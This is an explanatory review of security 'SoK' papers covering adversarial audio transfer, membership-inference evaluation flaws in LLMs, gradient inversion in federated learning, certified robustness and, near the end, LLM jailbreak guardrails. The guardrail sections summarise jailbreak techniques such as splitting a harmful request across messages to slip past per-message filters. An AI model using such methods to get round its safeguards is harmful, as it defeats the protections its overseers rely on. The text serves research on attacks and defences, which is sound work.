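The main table in Abdullah and colleagues' paper covers 18 attacks on speech systems, nine of them white-box. Thirteen of the attack papers didn't report the number of queries, and 13 didn't report how long the attack took. Only one attack worked over a telephone network, and it could cause errors but not produce a chosen phrase. Abdullah and colleagues found no defence against telephone attacks, and no published poisoning or privacy attacks on speech systems.

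Where a paper didn't report a test, Abdullah and colleagues emailed its authors and asked whether the attack would work. The table has separate symbols for untested attacks that the authors expected to work, expected to fail, or weren't sure about. If nobody replied, Abdullah and colleagues recorded that they themselves expected the attack to fail. This filled many gaps, but it means that most of the negative entries for transfer between models are opinions that needed to be tested by experiment.

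### The transfer experiment

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, on the same data with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers picked 98 test recordings that every copy transcribed correctly.

Abdullah and colleagues then used a gradient-based attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner to make one copy transcribe audio as phrases such as "open the door". Using 11 phrases, they produced 17,243 adversarial examples. None made another copy output the chosen phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions. Giving the copies the same seed made no difference. They attributed this to small random variations in how graphics chips carry out calculations, which led the copies to learn different decision boundaries. A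 second gradient-based attack produced 239,968 examples, and none of those transferred either.

They chose much easier targets to see whether transfer was possible at all. The attacker aimed for the transcription that the model already ranked second or third most likely, rather than "open the door".

| Target transcription | Transfer with low distortion | Transfer with high distortion |
|---|---|---|
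| Second most likely | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely | 3.0% | 31% |

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that the difficulty came from "some inherent property" of speech recognisers. The experiment was large but too narrow to support this. All the examples from the first attack came from 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase, and many were different stages of the same attack. Every model had the same architecture. An example counted as a success only if it produced the exact phrase, so the experiment didn't measure how often examples made another model mistranscribe the recording in other ways.

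### Later evidence on transfer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) soon contradicted the result in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, which was posted in March 2021 and is not on the public list of SoK papers. They suspected that the earlier examples were fitted too closely to one model. They used the same gradient-based attack on an early version of DeepSpeech, but added simulated noise while making the examples, so that the changes had to be more robust. Five of their ten phrases transferred to other systems, including a commercial Microsoft service.

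| Phrase | Examples | Transferred to a later DeepSpeech version | Transferred to Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

These results show that gradient-based attacks on speech can transfer, but not that they do so reliably. The examples for each phrase came from a single two-second clip of a song, saved at different stages of the attack. Chen and colleagues counted a success if the phrase appeared among the ten most likely transcriptions for DeepSpeech, or the five most likely for Microsoft. The added noise was also loud, since the music was only about 2 to 16 times as powerful.

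Abdullah co-wrote a study that found newer speech models more vulnerable, which limits the SoK's conclusion to older designs. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) tested models with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of speech without transcripts. They made 85 adversarial examples using three such models and tried them on 12 others, with speech about 1,000 times as powerful as the noise. On six of the 12, the output matched 50% to 81% of the words in the chosen text. Two models with different pretraining data scored about 20%, and four without this pretraining scored 6% to 8%.

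Olivier and colleagues then compared models of the same design with and without pretraining, and found that examples transferred well only when both the surrogate and the target were pretrained. They suggested that pretraining leads different models to learn similar features. Their measure gives credit for partly correct phrases, so it is more lenient than the SoK's. The attacks also caused error rates of 63% to 91%, measured against the correct transcription, on the four more resistant models. An attacker who only wants to garble a transcript may therefore succeed even on models where a chosen phrase rarely transfers.

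The SoK had suggested one exception to its rule. An earlier attack had transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to the commercial system iFlytek. Abdullah and colleagues guessed that iFlytek's developers had fine-tuned Kaldi, meaning they had continued training the public model on their own data. Fine-tuning might leave the decision boundaries mostly unchanged.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer directly in *TransferBreaker*. They made adversarial examples on four public speech models, then tried them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which they had not queried while making the examples. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The examples still transferred after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Their proposed defence, which trains the private model on examples that fool the public one and adds further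 safeguards, reduced the error rate to 27.8%. These attacks aimed only to cause errors, so they don't show that an attacker could insert a chosen command.

Abdullah and colleagues advised researchers to focus on defending against signal processing attacks and others already shown to work in black-box settings, because optimisation attacks rarely transferred between models. That was reasonable for the models they tested in 2020, but it is poor advice for an organisation that fine-tunes a public model today, because an attacker can download the same public model and use it as a surrogate.

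### How the auditors' choices affect the result

The two speech SoKs covered much of the same literature but found different gaps. Chen and colleagues sorted attacks by the part of the system they exploit, and complained that sorting by threat model doesn't show which parts researchers have neglected. They found, for example, that nobody had properly studied gradient masking or defensive distillation for speech. Both had already failed on images, so this gap probably didn't need filling.

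Some of the empty cells in Suya and colleagues' table also depend on how they coded the papers. Many attacks use a pretrained surrogate, a model that someone else has trained and released. Suya and colleagues counted these attackers as having no data, even if the surrogate was trained on a huge dataset. An attacker with plenty of dissimilar data could train a similar surrogate and use the same attacks, so the rows for that attacker are less neglected than they look. The column for top scores matters mainly when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. When any wrong label will do, most attacks need only the correct label's score, which a target that returns only top scores still provides until the attack succeeds.

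The choice of papers has a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 SoKs and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. The highest ratio, 34.4 to 1, was in Suya and colleagues' SoK on black-box attacks. Zhang considers the overall imbalance a problem for the field, but the individual ratios largely depend on whether an SoK is about attacks or defences. The ratio for an SoK on black-box attacks is therefore weak evidence that researchers neglect defences. Suya and colleagues also acknowledged that image classification is not a security-critical application, and that there was little evidence that their rankings would help anyone choose an attack on a malware classifier.

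Auditors may also favour their own work, even unintentionally. In the speech SoK, the two attacks with the fewest reported queries, 10 and 15, were by Abdullah, Traynor and colleagues. Traynor also co-developed the detection method that the SoK singled out as promising. Few queries and resistance to informed attackers are sensible criteria, but readers should know that the people who chose these criteria had methods that met them.

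A failed re-run is particularly hard to interpret because the method may be weak or the auditors may have used it badly. Suya and colleagues couldn't get BayesOpt to produce a particular wrong label within the query limit, so they compared it with RayS only on the easier task of producing any wrong label. They also tried another Bayesian attack, by Binxin Ru and colleagues, whose published results were better than those Suya's group got from BayesOpt. The published code ran extremely slowly and the attack failed. Ru's group did not respond to questions, so Suya's group left the attack out of the comparison.

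## Checking how privacy attacks were tested

The attacks in the audits above did make models produce wrong outputs, even where the comparisons between attacks were unfair. Many tests of membership inference on large language models had a more basic fault, because an attack could score well without using any information from the model.

### Members and non-members from different years

In the formal membership game, members and non-members come from the same population, and records are assigned to the training set at random. Researchers can do this with small models by training many of them, but a large language model costs too much to train just for a test. In 2023, two groups therefore used existing models and collected the texts afterwards. Their likely members came from sources that developers commonly train on, such as Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books. Their non-members came from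 the same sources but appeared after the developers stopped collecting data.

Both groups reported that their attacks worked. They measured success with the AUC, which is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Weijia Shi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.74 on Wikipedia excerpts and 0.88 on copyrighted books. By September 2024, other researchers had tested at least ten new attacks on the same or similar datasets.

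The members were all older than the non-members, so dates in the text could reveal membership. Suppose a test has 50 Wikipedia excerpts from before 2023 and 50 from later, and "2023" appears in 2 of the old excerpts and 40 of the new ones. Someone who answers "non-member" whenever "2023" appears and "member" otherwise will be right about 48 old excerpts and 40 new ones. That is 88 out of 100, or an AUC of 0.88, without access to the model.

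An attack that does query the model can pick up the same clue indirectly. Many attacks score a text by how well the model predicts it, on the assumption that models predict their training texts better. But a model trained before 2023 will also do badly on a report about a 2024 election because it has no information about that election, so the score may reflect the text's age. Humphries and colleagues' attacker could take a similar shortcut and succeed just by recognising the hospital.

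### A classifier that never uses the model

In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere (and How to Fix It)*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how well the texts in these datasets could, on their own, reveal which ones had been used in training. Matthieu Meeus had led the other of the two 2023 groups, so the paper partly criticises his own earlier work. The researchers trained a "bag of words" classifier, which counts common words and ignores their order, on 80% of the labelled texts in each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%.

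| Dataset | AUC of the original attack | AUC of the word counts | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia excerpts (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.86 | 0.97 or 0.997 (the paper gives both) | ebook, online |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% of each book | – | 0.89 | mediæval |
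| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010 |
| arXiv abstracts (ArXivMIA) | – | 0.60 | training, github |
| Stack Exchange posts (StackMIA) | – | 0.61 | magnetic, people |

Some of the clues would have been hard to foresee. Meeus's earlier group had tried to prevent the problem by choosing books with similar publication dates, all between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files, and the classifier detected the change. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book only reduced the AUC to 0.89, because books put online later contained less old-fashioned formatting and fewer racial slurs.

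These scores don't prove that the published attacks detected nothing. The word counter was trained on labelled members and non-members, an advantage that many of the attacks lacked, so its higher AUC doesn't make it the better detector of training data. But nobody can tell from these datasets whether an attack has detected membership or age, so rankings of attacks on them are unreliable too. Meeus and colleagues also worried that researchers who had used such data to test watermarking and unlearning might draw false conclusions about whether these methods protect anyone.

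Meeus and colleagues credit Michael Duan and colleagues with pointing out the flaw first, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). Duan's group found that attacks scored higher as the time gap between members and non-members widened. Pratyush Maini and colleagues soon raised the same concern. Debeshee Das and colleagues independently built a similar classifier, called a "blind" baseline, and posted their paper in the same week as Meeus's group. The SoK covers more datasets than Das's paper and re-runs many attacks under better conditions.

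### Fairer tests and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a random split. The developers of a few open models, including Pythia, published their training data and a randomly chosen portion they had held out. On texts taken directly from this split, the word counter's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, using a lightly filtered form of the split. Every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54, even for recent attacks whose inventors had reported that they beat older ones.

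Few developers publish such a split, and even in a random one, the held-out texts can overlap with the training data because texts on the internet repeat each other. Duan's group found that the held-out Wikipedia articles shared about a third of their seven-word sequences with the training data. For GitHub code, the figure was 77%. A "non-member" may therefore consist largely of text the model was trained on.

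Removing the overlapping texts can bring back the original flaw. When Duan's group dropped every non-member with more than 20% overlap, the rest were unusual enough for the word counter to reach an AUC of 0.73 to 0.86 on four of the six kinds of text tested. A milder filter, which dropped only texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences, brought the flaw back only for GitHub. It also isn't clear that researchers should remove the overlap. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on a whole novel has to distinguish that from training on its famous lines, which may be all over the internet.

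A developer can avoid most of the overlap by generating many random passages, adding some to the training data and keeping the rest as non-members. Meeus's group had already done this with CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.3 billion parameters. The best attack's AUC was 0.58 for passages repeated 10 times, 0.62 for those repeated 100 times and 0.70 for those repeated 1,000 times. The word counter scored 0.54 in all three cases.

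This method requires somebody to insert the passages before training starts. The passages were also stranger than ordinary writing, and few ordinary texts appear 1,000 times in a training set, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The results may also rank the attacks unfairly, because Meeus's group used the model LLaMA-2 to write the passages, and the attack that did best on passages repeated 1,000 times compared CroissantLLM's predictions with LLaMA-2's.

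Researchers can use less compute by fine-tuning an existing model on a random half of a small dataset and using the other half as non-members. They can then vary the number of parameters they update or the size of the dataset to see how this affects each attack. Fine-tuning is also worth testing in its own right, because companies often fine-tune on sensitive material such as medical or legal text. But nobody knows how well the results carry over to the much larger first stage of training, which matters most in copyright disputes.

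None of these methods helps with a model like GPT-4, whose developer released no random split. For such models Meeus and colleagues considered several corrections:

- **Beating the word counter.** An attack could count as successful only if it scores higher than a classifier that never uses the model. On WikiMIA that classifier already scores 0.99, which leaves almost no room for even an excellent attack. On other data, a better classifier might find differences that word counts miss.
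- **Taking texts from just before and just after the cut-off date.** The researchers tried this with OpenLLaMA, using arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March as non-members. The word counter's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.53, and the attacks scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The method needs a known cut-off date and a source that publishes a great deal every month, so it would work for news articles but probably not for crime novels.
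- **Selecting texts so that both groups use similar words.** Cédric Eichler and colleagues developed this approach. It can remove the differences that researchers know about, but it may leave others in place or add new ones.

The near-random scores don't rule out memorisation by language models. On Pythia each AUC had a standard error of about 0.013, so the test could easily have missed a small effect, and an average can hide a few texts that are badly exposed. The inserted passages show that some attacks work on text repeated often enough. But the re-runs do undermine the claim that the new attacks were a clear advance on the old ones. For testing attacks on short texts, Meeus and colleagues recommended the mildly filtered random split together with their own inserted passages.

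### Federated learning and gradient inversion

Federated learning is a way for several participants, called clients, to train one model together while each keeps its own data. Google has used it for its phone keyboard, and hospitals could use it to train on patients' scans without pooling them. Training repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to some of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
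3. The clients send back updates, which describe how their copies' parameters changed.
4. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts again.

The raw data never leaves the client, but the updates can reveal it. In a gradient inversion attack, someone who sees an update, usually the server, reconstructs the training records from it.

The arithmetic is simplest for one artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is an error signal times the corresponding input, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal alone. Suppose a client trains on the single record (3, 5) and the error signal is 0.2. The client sends (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and the server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover (3, 5) exactly. Suppose the client then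 adds a second record, (1, 7), with an error signal of 0.4. The gradients now add up to (1.0, 3.8) for the weights and 0.6 for the bias, and the same division gives about (1.7, 6.3), which is neither record.

Most attackers of deep networks search for the data instead of solving for it. They begin with a random image x′ and label y′, compute the gradient these would have produced, and keep adjusting them to reduce

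Dist(∇ℓ(x′, y′), g) + αR(x′).

Here ℓ is the loss, g is the gradient the client sent, and Dist measures the distance between the two gradients. R penalises unnatural images, such as those with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Other attackers search through the outputs of an image generator, so every candidate looks like a plausible picture.

### The conditions that attacks needed

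Two SoK papers on gradient inversion appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. *SoK: Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 107 publications and sorted the attackers into eight threat models. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also surveyed the attacks, but put much more effort into re-running them.

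Du and colleagues ranked attackers' assumptions on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the attacking server knows only the model, the gradient, and the size and number of the records. Level 1 adds general facts about images, such as their smoothness. The next levels add data similar to the client's (2), details of the client's training settings (3), and averages and variances that some networks compute for each batch (4). At level 5 the server tampers with the model to make it leak data. Only the assumptions at levels 0 and 1 seemed easy to meet in practice. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) had already pointed out two strong, unstated assumptions behind a leading attack.

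Many papers also had the client put all its data into one batch, take a single training step and send the exact gradient. Real clients usually take many steps and send only the total change to the model. Du and colleagues tested the effect of this difference with batches of four small photographs from CIFAR-10. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, and treated scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

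| Training steps before the client sends its update | Direct search (LPIPS) | Search with an image generator (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 |

When the client split its data into small batches, reconstructions generally failed within about six steps, even if the attacker knew the batch size. A client with thousands of records would take hundreds of steps.

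Larger batches protected clients too, but the average score hides part of the risk. Du and colleagues also reported how often the attacks recovered individual images. These are the results for the attack with an image generator:

| Images in the batch | Average LPIPS | Share of images recovered | Chance of recovering the most exposed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 48% | 83% |
| 20 | 0.097 | 5% | 55% |
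| 50 | 0.124 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.132 | 0.1% | 9% |

They took this as support for using the average, since the attack could not reliably recover even the most exposed image from a large batch. But a 9% chance that somebody's scan leaks might still worry a patient whose scan is in the batch.

It is also unclear how permanent these failures are. Du and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, a different batch can produce the same gradient, so the server can't be sure which one is real. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and the network in their experiments, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. The theorem therefore rules out exact recovery only for batches of more than about 3,600 images, whereas the attacks struggled with more than about 30. Du's group expected the practical limit to be far lower than the theoretical one, partly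 because attackers have limited computing power. But better search methods might close some of the gap. In one experiment on another network, GoogleNet, the attack did much better using the gradients of 2.27% of the parameters than using all of them (an LPIPS of 0.088 instead of 0.205).

Across nine networks, attacks worked mainly early in training. For one of them, reconstructions revealed nothing useful after about 15 of the 100 rounds. This protects clients who join late, but a curious server is there from the first round and can keep the early updates. The content of the images also mattered. Reconstructed clocks had the right outline but didn't show the time, and numbers and text disappeared.

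Finally, Du and colleagues tested simple processing that clients often already apply to their updates, mainly to save bandwidth. Rounding each number to two bits stopped the attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 5% in one test with ResNet-18. This result is more convincing because they gave the attacker an easy target, a client with only ten images in a single batch. However, their general standard for acceptable accuracy was generous, allowing a loss of up to 30%.

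Clipping, a kind of processing that caps extreme values, had almost no effect on the attacks. Kai Yue and colleagues had argued in 2023 that obscuring gradients gave a false sense of security, and Du's group replied that Yue's group had not tested the defences in a practical setting. But when Du's group ran Yue's attack in their setting, it produced recognisable images in two of four tests against clipping and one of four against sparsification, in which the client sends only the largest values. It failed in all four tests against rounding and all four against added noise.

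### How large the practical risk is

The two SoK papers largely agree about attacks by a server that follows the rules. Carletti and colleagues also concluded that the success of search-based attacks is not guaranteed and depends heavily on the experimental set-up. They considered a client most vulnerable when it trains a ResNet for a single step on a small batch. Both groups doubted attacks that need data very similar to the client's.

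Researchers disagree about how serious a threat servers pose when they tamper with the model. Du and colleagues left such servers out of their experiments because clients could easily notice a strange layer or large changes to the parameters. Carletti and colleagues wrote that researchers used to dismiss these attacks for that reason, but that newer attacks make changes that are hard to detect, which could increase the practical threat. Clients also lacked defences against these stealthy changes. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check that clients can run on the model before training, and concludes that with such checks these attacks are not a serious threat. Such checks only help clients who run them. A later paper from Carletti's group, *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), also examines whether these attacks can be detected.

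The groups also differ on measurement and defence. Carletti and colleagues warned that image-similarity scores often understate the privacy risk of an approximate reconstruction, and Du's verdict rests mostly on such a score. A blurred face can score poorly and still identify someone. The lost clock times show that these scores can also overstate the risk. Carletti's group thought that altering updates could make a model significantly less useful, whereas Du's found that rounding usually didn't. They may disagree because they had different alterations in mind, since noise strong enough for differential privacy reduces accuracy much more than rounding does.

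Du and colleagues summed up gradient inversion as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Researchers who demonstrated it on a batch of one can fairly reply that people had recommended federated learning because data is supposedly safe if it never leaves the device, and a single reconstructed photograph refutes that claim. Zhang notes that claims about attacks "need only be existential", while claims about defences are "implicitly universal". Zhang sees this asymmetry as unfair to people who work on defences, but it follows from what the two sides are claiming.

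The reply has limits. Reconstructing one record doesn't show that a bank whose branches each train on thousands of records is at risk. Du's measurements are a better guide to that risk. The reply also doesn't justify the membership results on datasets like WikiMIA. An image recovered from a batch of one did come from the gradient, however convenient the conditions, but a high score on WikiMIA might have come from the dates of the texts.

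Newer attacks also work under less restrictive conditions. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method that lets a server that follows the rules exactly recover a batch of more than one record. Its running time grew exponentially with batch size, which a successor, *SPEAR++*, set out to fix. At the same conference as the two SoKs, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, on reconstructing data in realistic settings. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that some attacks combine leaks from several rounds of training, so testing one update at a time may understate what a server can learn.

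## Comparing defences on one scale: certified robustness and jailbreak guardrails

Of the 16 SoK papers whose references Zhang classified, 11 cite more attack papers than defence papers. A few of the exceptions collect the defences against one threat, sort them by how they work and test them under the same conditions. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2023) does this for methods that prove a model safe against small changes to its input. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does the same for tools that try to stop jailbreaks but rarely come with any proof.

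### What a certificate proves

Defences that only masked gradients looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. A robustness certificate is meant to prevent this by proving that no change to a particular input, within a stated limit, can make the model misclassify it, even if the attacker knows everything about the model.

Let x₀ be an image with the correct label y₀, and let f_y(x) be the score that the model gives to class y for the image x. For each wrong class y′, the verifier looks for the smallest lead that the correct class can have:

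M(y′) = min [f_y₀(x) − f_y′(x)], over all x within distance ε of x₀.

If M(y′) is above zero for every wrong class, the correct class always wins and the certificate holds.

The limit depends on how one measures distance. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, an ℓ2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the model gives the right label for every change within the limit.

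### Complete and incomplete verification

A verifier may fail to certify an image because an adversarial example exists or because the method was too crude to find a proof. A final answer of "not verified" from complete verification means that an adversarial example exists, while the same answer from incomplete verification could mean either.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two neurons, a and b, both output x, and the correct class leads by a − b + 0.1. Since a and b are equal, the lead is always 0.1 and the network is robust here. Interval bound propagation, the simplest incomplete method, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which are 0.4 and 0.6 for both a and b. These ranges don't capture that a and b are always equal, so the method puts the lead somewhere between −0.1 and 0.3 and can't certify the input.

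A complete method can find the true minimum, usually by splitting the problem into cases. These methods work best on networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. The leading approach, branch and bound, first tries a quick incomplete check. If that fails, it picks an undecided neuron, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and repeats the check on each.

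Thirty undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Complete verification is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast on every network. Good heuristics still help a lot. Li and colleagues report that branch and bound could verify networks with up to about 100,000 neurons within several minutes if developers had trained them to be easy to certify. For other networks, the limit was about 10,000 neurons and six layers.

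Most incomplete methods replace each neuron's nonlinear activation with linear bounds. The tightest version that treats neurons one at a time uses linear programming and typically certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete method does, yet it can still take hours or days for one small image. Interval bounds need only a few multiplications per layer, but on an ordinary large network they are too wide to certify any robustness.

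Better engineering can improve the trade-off between tightness and scale but probably can't remove it. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that complete verification would certify.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it doesn't require analysing the network's internals. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the original network.

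The idea is that a small change to the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies. If the correct class wins by a wide margin before the change, it should still win afterwards. Some early certificates used the mathematics of differential privacy, with the pixels in place of training records. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues then derived the exact limit for normally distributed noise:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

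Here R is the certified ℓ2 radius and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The network assigns a noisy copy of the input to the correct class with probability p_A and to the runner-up with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.64, so R is about 0.73.

In practice, researchers often estimate only p_A and assume that the runner-up gets everything else. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

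R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This version is easy to derive. In the worst case, all the network's errors lie beyond a flat boundary on one side of the image. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 0.64 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image a distance r towards the boundary lowers the probability of the correct class to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

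The probability reaches one half when r is 0.64, and the correct class has a majority at any smaller r. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that this arrangement of the errors is the worst case for the defender.

The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies of each image to choose the label and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies got the correct label, the defender could assume that p_A was at least about 0.897, and the radius would fall slightly to 0.63. Even if every copy agreed, the radius could not exceed about 1.9 at this noise level, because the defender can't establish from 100,000 samples that p_A is exactly 1.

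More noise doesn't necessarily help. If the defender doubles σ to 1 and the network then classifies only 75% of the copies correctly, the radius is 0.67, hardly more than before. The noise also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change one value by 0.64, or every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by about 3/255, which is three steps on the usual brightness scale. On a 224 × 224 image, the same radius allows less than half a step per value. For this reason, smoothing gives useful ℓ2 certificates for large photographs but weak ℓ∞ ones. Researchers have proved that methods using only these class probabilities can't avoid this weakness in ℓ∞ certificates.

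### What the benchmark found

Li and colleagues built a toolkit for more than 20 verification and training methods. They tested methods that give deterministic certificates separately from those that give probabilistic ones, because the two kinds mean different things and apply to different models.

The deterministic verifiers were tested on seven networks with 50 to about 200,000 neurons, trained in two ways. One was adversarial training, and the other was certified training, which directly improves the bounds that a verifier later computes. Every verifier ran on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, and an image counted as uncertified if the verifier didn't finish within 60 seconds. Each network was also attacked with a 100-step gradient attack.

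| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons | Adversarial | 33% | 22% | 19% |
| 50 neurons | Certified | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| Convolutional network A | Adversarial | 44% | 34% | 8% |
| Convolutional network A | Certified | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| About 200,000 neurons | Adversarial | 66% | 41% | 0% |
| About 200,000 neurons | Certified | 46% | 31% | 28% |

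An attack can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. For network A with certified training, both limits are 34%, so that is its true robust accuracy on those 100 images. For the largest network with adversarial training, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. Its certified accuracy is zero because no verifier could prove it robust on any image within a minute, which doesn't show that the network is weak.

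That network also did better under attack than the one with certified training, and it correctly classified 20 more of the 100 unaltered images. A developer who wants a certificate may therefore have to accept more mistakes on unaltered images.

Results also depend on the verifier. Interval bounds certified 28% of the images for the largest network with certified training, but none for any of the seven networks with adversarial training. Certified training often optimizes one kind of bound, and other verifiers may benefit little from it. Oddly, training with the loosest bounds often gives some of the best certified accuracies. Li and colleagues mention a conjecture that tighter bounds make training harder because they change more abruptly as the parameters change, but nobody had a full explanation.

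The benchmark also gives some support to ordinary attack tests, because complete verification and strong attacks ranked defences without robustness proofs in the same order on small and medium networks.

For smoothing, Li and colleagues compared different proofs for the same type of network with the same training and noise, using 500 CIFAR-10 images. These are the certified accuracies at three ℓ2 radii:

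| Basis of the proof | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 34.2% | 14.8% | 2.2% |
| f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are | 62.2% | 41.8% | 19.2% |
| Neyman–Pearson lemma | 68.8% | 46.8% | 25.4% |

The better proof doubled certified accuracy at the smallest radius without any change to the defence. On another network, combining adversarial training with pretraining raised certified accuracy at that radius from 61.2% to 81.8%.

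The paper also includes a leaderboard of the best results other researchers had published by 1 August 2022. On the MNIST digits, certified accuracy was 93.2% with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, which is impressive because a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image the same grey. On CIFAR-10, it was 68.2% with a limit of 2/255 and 40.06% with 8/255. The best models at the time classified over 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks. On ImageNet, only smoothing achieved any certified accuracy, with 38.2% at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 and 30.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.

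Later work has cast doubt on comparisons between such published figures. *CTBench*, a 2025 library and benchmark for certified training, compares methods for deterministic certificates using the same training schedules, the same verifiers and carefully tuned settings. Almost all of the methods did better than in their original papers, and the gains were about as large as those researchers had credited to new algorithms. Rankings based on published scores therefore partly reflect how well each group tuned its method. The older figures remain valid lower limits for the original models, but they probably understate what the methods could achieve.

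### Guardrails and how they differ

Language models present a different problem because a jailbreak can be any prompt that gets past the safeguards, whether or not it resembles a particular harmless one. A guardrail is a defence outside the model that monitors and controls its inputs and outputs. It can supplement the model's safety training, and a company can often add one without retraining the model.

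Wang and colleagues sort guardrails along six dimensions. A guardrail may act before the model processes the prompt, while the model generates the answer, or afterwards. It may apply fixed rules, use a small trained classifier, or use another language model to evaluate the text. Some guardrails examine individual words or word fragments, and others a whole prompt or conversation. Guardrails also differ in whether they stay fixed or adapt, whether they need access to the model's internals, and whether they explain their decisions.

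These differences determine which attacks a guardrail could stop. A filter that reads one message at a time may miss a harmful request spread over six harmless-looking messages. A tool that reads the model's internal activations might detect something that isn't in the text, but a customer who rents a closed model can't install it.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify attacks and defences in more detail in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, based on 272 studies. Some black-box attackers disguise a request, split it into parts or hide its purpose. Others search automatically for a prompt that works, use another language model to write one, or build up to the request over several messages. White-box attackers can also optimise the prompt with gradients or alter the model. Hong and colleagues divide defences into detection, which flags a suspicious prompt, answer or internal state,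 and mitigation, which changes something to make harm less likely. They include safety training, which Wang's definition of a guardrail excludes.

A method can have several labels in Hong's taxonomy. In a third SoK, which appeared at the same 2026 symposium as Wang's, Xu and colleagues instead assigned each overlapping method only to the category that best described it. Single labels make totals easier to read, but a table of them may not show that an attack combines two techniques.

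### Security, efficiency and utility

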